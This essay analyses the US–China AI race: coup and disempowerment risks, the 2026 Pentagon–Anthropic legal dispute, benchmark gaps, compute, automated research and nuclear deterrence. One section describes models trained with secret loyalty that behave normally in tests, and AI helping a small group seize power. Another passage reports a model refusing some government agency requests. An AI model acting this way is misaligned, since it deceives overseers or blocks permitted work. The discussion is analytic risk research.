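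A contest with a foreign power can also weaken domestic checks on government power. In 1918 the socialist leader Eugene Debs was sentenced to ten years in prison for a speech against World War I. During the Cold War the FBI justified its wiretaps on Martin Luther King by alleging communist influence. Congress and the courts later corrected some of these abuses, partly because the emergencies ended. A race for AI dominance without an end would give officials a permanent reason to ask for secrecy and special powers.

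### How a few people could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe an extreme version of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Like Amodei, they worry that AI could replace people who might refuse orders, and they identify three ways a small group could use it to seize power.

The first is open loyalty to one leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow his orders, even illegal ones. He might do this gradually and give plausible reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with China.

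A second way is secret loyalty, where a company's chief executive or a small group of engineers could train a model to behave normally in tests but serve them when it matters. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The armed forces might install such systems without knowing about the loyalty.

The third is exclusive access. The leaders of the most advanced AI project could keep its best models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or hack the military. Everyone else would have weaker systems and might not know what the best ones could do.

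Exclusive access is more dangerous when the lead is larger. A single national project like the one the USCC proposed might put America further ahead of China, but it would also put the strongest AI under one chain of command. Several American companies of roughly equal strength would be harder for one group to capture, though they would race against one another.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and giving several companies and branches of government access to the strongest models. None of these measures would protect America from China directly, and sharing access would create more chances for spies. Nobody has yet used AI to carry out such a coup, and doing so would require AI that could do much more of the work of an army or civil service than current systems do.

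### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose control of their government without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence a state deliberately, by voting and protesting, but also because the state needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper suggests that governments extended political rights and paid for schools partly because they needed willing soldiers and educated workers.

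If AI did most of this work, a government could more easily ignore its citizens. In the 2024 fiscal year, individual income taxes and payroll taxes provided about 84% of American federal revenue. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on a few AI companies would have more reason to please those companies than to keep the public healthy and employed. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to an oil state, which can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite without asking much of anyone else.

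Elections might continue throughout. Politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass and even to interpret existing ones, while voters would find government decisions harder to understand. Companies that profited from automation could spend some of that money lobbying for more. Each step might bring cheaper services or less crime, so people would have little reason to resist any one of them.

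International rivalry would speed this up, because a country that kept people in charge of its army or economy might fall behind one that didn't. In Tilly's account, competition between states once gave rulers a reason to share power with their citizens, whose help they needed. Competition in AI could instead give rulers a reason to do without that help. The process would affect China too, and the country that led in AI might be the first to go through it.

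The comparison with oil states is weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who studied countries over many decades, found no general tendency for oil and minerals to produce dictatorship, though other researchers dispute this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. Governments could give citizens shares in AI companies before wages collapsed, while voters still had the power to insist on it. But Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

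### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic came into conflict over whether a supplier may limit what the armed forces do with its AI. The dispute tested how well American checks work.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

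On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or he might compel it under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it.

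Hegseth designated the company a risk under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation under the first law, a defence procurement statute. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond first. Officials had claimed that Anthropic kept secret access to Claude after delivery, but they dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Lin also thought it odd that the government had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security and then, days later, called it a danger. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

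A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The panel ruled two to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, took seriously Hegseth's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The government had insisted that the two designations were separate actions, as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reports, so both rulings can stand.

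The majority's fear has some basis. Anthropic could not enforce its terms remotely, but a model can refuse a request because of its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic and its partners dealt with the problem. The same fear would apply to AI trained to refuse to help with a coup, which a general could see as unreliable even though the training would protect citizens.

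Anthropic's lawyer responded to this argument at the hearing in May by saying that the government can choose not to buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The government's lawyer replied that the issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, said at the hearing that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", Law & Crime reports.

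On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). That is almost word for word what Pettit means by domination. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

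American checks worked better here than Chinese ones would have. Anthropic published its objections, sued a president and won one of its two cases within six months. After Chinese regulators stopped Ant Group's stock-market debut, Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view for about three months, and he never sued them.

But a small supplier would probably have given in. Anthropic is a rich company with excellent lawyers, and 149 former judges were among those who supported it in court. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation during the case, calling the harm a "relatively contained risk" to one company.

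The dispute also did little for the people the ban on mass surveillance was supposed to protect. They were not parties to the contract, and the Pentagon can buy AI from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, and even Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. Americans therefore depend on the law to limit surveillance, and the law has gaps. For example, federal agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. AI makes it much cheaper to search such records for patterns.

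### Five people and institutions

Whether Chinese or American control is worse depends on who relies on the AI.

| Who relies on the AI | Main danger from Chinese control | Main danger from American control | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US defence agency | Sabotage in a war | A supplier's refusals | Chinese, by far |
| An ordinary American | Spying, and attacks on infrastructure | Surveillance and unjust punishment | Chinese, while American checks work |
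| A Chinese dissident in America | Threats to her and her family | Deportation | Chinese, by far |
| A ministry in Kenya | Spying and pressure | Spying, pressure and sanctions | Unclear |
| An American whose government has escaped its checks | Spying, and attacks on infrastructure | Punishment with no appeal | American |

A **US defence agency** has the easiest choice, because one of its main jobs is preparing for a possible war with China. The worst problem it faces with an American supplier is a dispute like the one with Anthropic, in which Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another company, and Beijing would not offer that help during a war.

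The Chinese government has little interest in most ordinary Americans as individuals, so their main danger from Chinese control is collective, such as an attack on the power grid. The danger from the US government varies from person to person. A retired accountant in Ohio may never have trouble with it, but an immigrant without papers or a protest organiser has much more to fear and much more reason to care whether the courts work.

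A **Chinese dissident in America** has less to fear from the American government, which is foreign to her, than from her own. Beijing can question or imprison her relatives, and it has shown an interest in using AI to follow its critics abroad. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts whose users seemed to be developing a tool to watch for anti-China protests in Western countries and report on them to Chinese security services. American control can harm her too. In 2025 immigration officers detained Guan Heng, who had filmed detention sites in Xinjiang, and the government tried to deport him, but a judge granted him asylum in January 2026.

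Both powers have reportedly spied on Kenya. Reuters reported in 2023 that Chinese hackers had spent years breaking into Kenyan ministries, apparently in part to learn how the country would repay its debts to China. Beijing denied the report. In 2014 The Intercept reported that the NSA was collecting records of Kenyans' phone calls. A Kenyan ministry has no vote in either country and can expect little help from their courts. Its best protection is being able to switch suppliers, so dominance by either country would make it worse off.

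Kenyan citizens may see this differently from the ministry. The national human rights commission counted 82 abductions or disappearances between the mass protests of June 2024 and the end of that year. A student who marched in Nairobi might reasonably prefer a chatbot run from California or Hangzhou to one run by her own government.

The last case is an **American whose government has escaped its checks**. Suppose a president ignores court orders and postpones elections. American AI companies would have to obey him or lose their businesses, and he could use their systems to find his opponents. A Chinese service might be safer for those opponents because Beijing has no police in the United States, though Beijing could betray them in a deal with the president. American dominance would make their position worse, since no foreign government would be strong enough to put pressure on him. In the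 earlier calculation about racing, the break-even value of rival control was 0.75, but for these people rival control could be worth more than control at home.

Americans choosing a policy in 2026 can't know what their own position in the country will be in twenty years. An AI lead that lasted for decades would pass to every president elected in that time, and even a small risk per term adds up if the power is meant to be permanent. For illustration, if each of the next eight presidential terms carried a 2% risk that the government would escape its checks, the total risk over those 32 years would be about 15%.

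### Whom people trust with AI

Many Americans have little confidence in the institutions that control AI at home. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, reported in April 2025 that 62% of American adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% said the same of American companies developing and using it responsibly.

Pew also asked people in 25 countries in the spring of 2025 whom they trusted to regulate AI. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. This gives some support to the third step, since people tended to trust their own government more than either superpower. It also suggests that many people consider China worse than the United States but don't consider the United States safe. The survey asked only about regulating AI, and people would probably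 be less willing to trust any of the four to control the AI that everyone uses.

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while about one in ten preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen America in its competition with China, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want that result.

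In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked more directly about a race. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The wording helped the careful option, because it mentioned keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Neither survey mentioned that caution might let China take the lead, so some who chose caution may have assumed America could slow down and stay ahead.

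## How large the American lead is and what it could secure

The size of the American lead determines whether the United States could slow down and still be ahead of China. The fourth step of the argument about dependence, which holds that only leading in AI prevents a rival's influence, also depends on the size of the lead. A lead can prevent that influence only if it is large enough and lasts long enough.

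### Measuring the gap in months

Testers usually measure the gap by how long ago an American model first performed as well as the best Chinese model does now. If that was six months ago, China is six months behind by this measure. China could take more or less time than that to match today's American models, depending on how fast its developers improve their own, so any figure for the catch-up time is a forecast.

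Testers also have to combine many results into one score. Epoch AI uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability, C, and each test a difficulty, D. The model's predicted score on the test is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the results together, so nobody has to decide how much each test should count, though somebody still has to choose the tests.

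By Epoch AI's measure, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed models and found an average gap of four months.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, found a wider gap when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models. Its nine tests covered hacking, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. Two used questions that CAISI or the test's makers had kept private, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers.

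In a comparison limited to hacking, Britain's AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. The model "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled his report on the model "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world.

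In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated K3's lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's. Short programming jobs and tasks for agents, which K3 does well, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index by weight. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

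K3's score on Epoch AI's scale was preliminary, with a margin of uncertainty about four points wide. Epoch AI says the best models gain 14 points a year on that scale, so the margin equals almost four months of progress. A second blogger, TheZvi, wrote in *On Kimi K3* that the lag was at least four months and guessed six.

Moonshot had published results on 35 tests of its own choosing, none of them about hacking. UK AISI and CAISI tested K3's hacking ability within a week. They gave the model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and it never took full control of the program. The best American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the best two models did so six and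 seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figures show what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do.

Comparisons of released models also leave out unreleased ones. K3 came out 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, but Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview, a model of about the same ability, since 24 February, almost five months before K3 came out. Public tests therefore probably understate the American lead, unless Chinese companies are holding back equally good models.

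### The gap at the end of 2026

Some much-quoted figures give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported about 3%, "the lowest on record", in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages come from different tests, and none can be converted into time. When the best models all score around 90% on a test, a model that is a year behind may score only a few points lower.

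On 8 December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The gap had been 4 points in January.

A revision of the index, which now gives 60% of its weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex agent tasks, caused part of the change. But the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. At that pace, American models would take about three months to gain 18 points, and Chinese models more than 18 months. One month is far too short to establish a trend, but the example shows how a lead that American models built quickly could take Chinese models much longer to close.

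The Chinese models in this comparison weren't cheap either. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 points at $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. In the spring, CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, so the price advantage seems to vary with the model and the task.

| Who measured the gap | Models compared with the American or closed frontier | Gap |
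|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| scaling01, with Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, with Artificial Analysis's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

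The figures for the first three-quarters of 2026 most reasonably suggest an American lead of four to eight months, which may since have grown. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation. However, Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that America has three companies at the frontier and China has dozens close behind. Trouble at one Chinese company would therefore not set the country back far.

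### Chips, electricity, people and robots

America's lead in compute is much larger than its lead in models. *The Myth of the AI Race* (Kahl, 2026) estimates that American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10%. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the American share of AI chip cluster performance at 75% and the Chinese share at 15% as of May 2025. The American share is therefore roughly five to seven times the Chinese share.

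The American lead in computing power will probably widen. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Huawei's output could still grow over that period, since its share would halve if its output rose by 50% while Nvidia's tripled. Huawei accounts for about half of the Chinese AI chips sold in China, according to *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), so the country's total may be nearer 8% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 4% in 2027. The American total is also larger than Nvidia's, because Google and Amazon design chips too.

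China's main difficulty is making the chips. Without the most advanced lithography machines, its factories have to pass each silicon wafer through older ones several times, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. China also can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an advanced lithography machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Smuggled and rented American chips make up part of the shortfall.

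American companies also have far more to spend. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company together planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years.

China is well ahead in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80% of it solar and wind. If those plants average a fifth of their maximum output, they supply about 108 gigawatts, more than twice the average of about 49 gigawatts that the International Energy Agency expects all American data centres to use in 2030. Plentiful power helps China run Huawei's systems, which link many weaker chips together and use more electricity for the same work, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

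According to CFR, China trains almost half of the world's top AI researchers, and the United States attracts the best of them. America's advantage in talent therefore depends partly on whether Chinese researchers still want to come and can get visas.

China's clearest lead is in robots. Its factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world total, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. One Chinese company, Unitree, made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies are ahead in driverless cars and in the models that control robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to match the scale of Chinese manufacturing.

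### Several races at once

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, concludes that neither country is likely to win the AI race. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, he expects an "asymmetric" division in which American companies provide the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies spread slightly weaker but cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories. Six months earlier, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre had counted at least five races, including one to invent, one to bring AI into the economy, one to bring it into national security agencies and one to shape the world's AI ecosystem.

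Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by Chan, makes a similar case by looking at Chinese companies. They compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, partly because they lack the chips to compete on model size. Moonshot and Alibaba, for example, store their models' parameters in only four bits each, which saves memory but slightly lowers quality. Many Chinese models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each word they produce.

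The fourth step assumes that a country either leads in AI as a whole or doesn't. If Kahl and Chan are right, a country can lead in models and still depend on its rival for robots, batteries or the free models that its start-ups build on, and spending more on frontier AI wouldn't end that dependence.

Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* goes further, claiming that benchmark leads flip every month and bring no lasting advantage. Companies do change places that often, but every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American. It is harder to say whether that consistent lead brings a lasting advantage.

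### How months could become a decisive advantage

A six-month lead is small, but it could grow enough to overpower rivals once AI systems do AI research by themselves. The leader's government could then interfere with rivals' AI projects, build a much stronger economy and develop new weapons, according to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). This would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

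Suppose America is six months ahead when its AI takes over the research, and progress becomes five times as fast. By the time China reaches the same point, America will have made another 30 months of progress at the old pace. A tester who compared the dates when the two countries reached that point would still report a gap of six months. If China then speeds up fivefold too, the gap in ability stays the same. If China only doubles its speed because it has fewer chips, the gap grows every month by three months of progress at the old pace.

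This may already be happening on a small scale. TheZvi writes that "the months are denser now." Epoch AI put the average gap in 2026 at four months, which corresponds to 8 points of ability. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would have taken almost seven months.

AI also does more of the research than it used to. Huxiu reports that Claude now leads 26% of research and development at Anthropic, up from less than 1%. At OpenAI, each researcher's agents run for the equivalent of 5.7 working days every day, up from half a day.

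These figures don't yet imply a fivefold acceleration. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). At 80% it would go five times as fast, and at 95% twenty times, so the acceleration could come late and suddenly. This calculation leaves out experiments, which take time and scarce chips whether people or AI design them. The chip shortage would slow Chinese developers more than others.

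China might not be far behind in automating research. K3 was about as good as Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently, which saves AI researchers time and money. However, Huxiu cites an estimate that a leading American developer has more than 36 times DeepSeek's compute, so American companies could run many more automated researchers even if the models were equally good.

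### Copying, theft and distillation

A rival could also steal the model that does the research. At four bits per parameter, a model the size of K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a consumer drive. But China would still need chips to run it, and with a fifth to a seventh of America's compute, it could run far fewer copies, so theft would close only part of the gap.

Distillation gives rivals some of a model's abilities without a break-in. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since the autumn of 2025, and listed distillation, luck and the greater ease of following than leading as possible reasons. Chan thinks distillation can help only up to a point, and that Chinese laboratories have also made real innovations.

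An American company can prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it private, because distillation requires access to the model's answers. But then nobody outside the company can use the model. The argument about dependence is about customers, and protecting a lead in capability may mean giving up some of the customers that the lead was supposed to win.

### Ding on decades of adoption

Jeffrey Ding, who criticized Anthropic's scenarios, doubts that being first matters much. For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are used in almost every industry. He found that they shift power between countries over decades, and that the gains go mainly to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the stronger chemical industry and more leading scientists,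 but America overtook the other industrial powers because it trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and used machine tools throughout its factories.

Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. In 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and didn't supply half until about 1920. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked before they gained much from electricity. Armed forces were also slow to adapt. Ding writes in ChinAI that electricity changed them mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons.

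If AI follows this pattern, a six-month lead in models has almost no effect on the balance of power. But the pattern is also a reason to worry less about China, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding sees this as part of a general weakness in spreading new technology, which is hard to reconcile with Kahl's and Chan's view that China is strong in adoption. China may be good at putting robots in factories but poor at getting small companies to change their software.

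Unlike electricity, an AI that can do its own research might also write the software, train the staff and plan the reorganisation that adoption requires. Ding answers this objection with an experiment at OpenAI, in which three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad code, and their main job became designing instructions and checks for it. Ding argues that such changes would be much harder for an army or an entire economy.

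His example shows that early automation creates new work, but cleaning up bad code is the kind of work that better models reduce. Factories, laws and the training of soldiers are slower to change. AI is therefore most likely to break the historical pattern in areas where it can act through software alone, above all in hacking. A lead of a few months already matters there, because if American models find a flaw four to seven months before a downloadable model can, defenders have that long to repair it.

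### What nuclear weapons would still deter

Even if America built a superintelligence well before China, it would still face a rival with several hundred nuclear warheads. The political scientist James Fearon explains why that matters in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side could expect to win a war between great powers. Now a weaker side that cares more about the outcome may prevail by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. To avoid being deterred by an enemy's nuclear weapons, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of them or a nearly perfect defence against them.

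Fearon thinks AI will provide neither a disarming strike nor a perfect missile shield. A disarming strike would require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work together on the first try, because nobody can rehearse it against a real enemy. The defender can use decoys, move its launchers at random and keep its control systems off any network. Even if one side had a perfect missile shield, the other could smuggle bombs in by land or sea.

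The number of targets alone makes success unlikely. Suppose China could retaliate from 300 launchers and an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, three would survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be about 5%. Even at 99.9% per launcher, at least one would have a one-in-four chance of surviving. A cyberattack that disabled all the launchers together would avoid this problem, which is why Fearon emphasizes isolating control systems so strongly. Most leaders wouldn't attack if even 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal might survive, according to the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*.

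Fearon accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike and that this would be dangerous in a crisis, but he expects the threatened country to respond in time. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is less confident. In a related essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could produce sensors good enough to find submarines and mobile launchers, and more accurate missiles to hit them.

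Building and installing a worldwide network of sensors would normally take years, so a country six months behind would probably see part of the threat coming and have its own AI to help with countermeasures, while a country effectively decades behind might not. Pimpale's scenario therefore depends on automated research producing an enormous gap and on factories keeping up with the new designs.

Fearon's argument weakens two reasons for racing, the hope of dominating a rival and the fear of being dominated by one. If China's nuclear weapons could deter a United States that had superintelligence, American nuclear weapons could deter China in the same position. But this deterrence wouldn't protect Kenya, which has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear ally. Nuclear weapons also do little against pressure too small to justify a nuclear threat, such as switching off a ministry's AI.

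### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical test of what such a lead could secure is the period when only the United States had the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner suggests in Situational Awareness that only nuclear weapons may compare with the military advantage superintelligence would give. The monopoly lasted 49 months, from the first American nuclear test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. That is more than three times as long as the largest gap Epoch AI has measured between American and Chinese models. The United States was also further ahead then, because the Soviet Union had no bombs, while China already has good AI.

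The American nuclear monopoly secured little. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused and continued its own bomb project. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In June Stalin blockaded West Berlin, and President Truman responded with an airlift rather than using the bomb. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, but historians disagree about whether Stalin ever intended one.

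Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute American restraint to ethical and political limits, but the United States also faced practical ones. It had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and had sent most of its wartime army home. Its nuclear monopoly then ended sooner than expected. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed the bomb's design to Soviet agents, and as late as July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely have a bomb in mid-1953.

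A lead in AI could be more useful than the bomb was. AI could help design its successor or run a factory, which a bomb can't do. It could also allow smaller threats. A president can threaten to destroy a city but can't easily use that threat to win a trade dispute. With an AI that could break into almost any network, he could threaten to shut down one port for a day, and a leader who wouldn't kill a hundred thousand people might well carry out that threat. The years when only the United States had the bomb are therefore better evidence that leads end early than that governments won't use them.

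### How much of a lead each goal needs

| Goal | Lead needed | For how long | Do the data show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Americans from depending on Chinese AI | None, if American models are good enough | As long as people rely on AI | Yes |
| Offer other countries an alternative | None in capability, but good prices and open-weight models | The same | Partly: America is strong in hosted models and weaker in open ones |
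| Repair software flaws before a rival can exploit them | A few months | Continuously | Yes, though four to seven months may be too short for slow institutions |
| Slow down for safety work and stay ahead | Longer than the slowdown | Through the dangerous period | Enough for a pause of a few months, not a year |
| Win a conventional war | Probably years, in equipment that forces already use | Until the war is over | No: tests of models don't measure this |
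| Overpower a nuclear-armed China | Enough to defeat its deterrent, which nobody can put in months | Until China can no longer catch up | No |

The goals most closely tied to the argument about dependence need the smallest lead, because an alternative to Chinese AI only has to be good enough. The fourth step is false for this purpose. Other countries would gain more from a good American open-weight model than from closed American models extending their lead.

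A lead protects people from a rival's hackers, including people who never use the rival's AI. That supports a weaker version of the fourth step, in which America needs to stay some months ahead in cyber abilities and use that time to repair its systems. It would gain little from those months if hospitals and water companies took a year to install the repairs.

Anthropic wants America to lead China by 12 to 24 months by 2028. At its widest since 2023, the lead has reached that range, but it hasn't stayed there. Compute is the best reason to think it could, because the ratio of American to Chinese compute is already at least five to one and seems to be rising. So far, that advantage in chips has produced a lead of only months in models.

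A decisive strategic advantage would require AI that does almost all research by itself, a rival that can't steal or copy the results, factories that can quickly turn them into weapons, and a way around nuclear deterrence. The evidence from 2026 suggests only that the first of these has begun. Testers could give some warning of the rest by estimating how long China would need to match the best American models, including unreleased ones, as well as how long ago America passed China's current level. If AI was taking over research and only one country was benefiting, the estimate of China's catch-up time would grow first.
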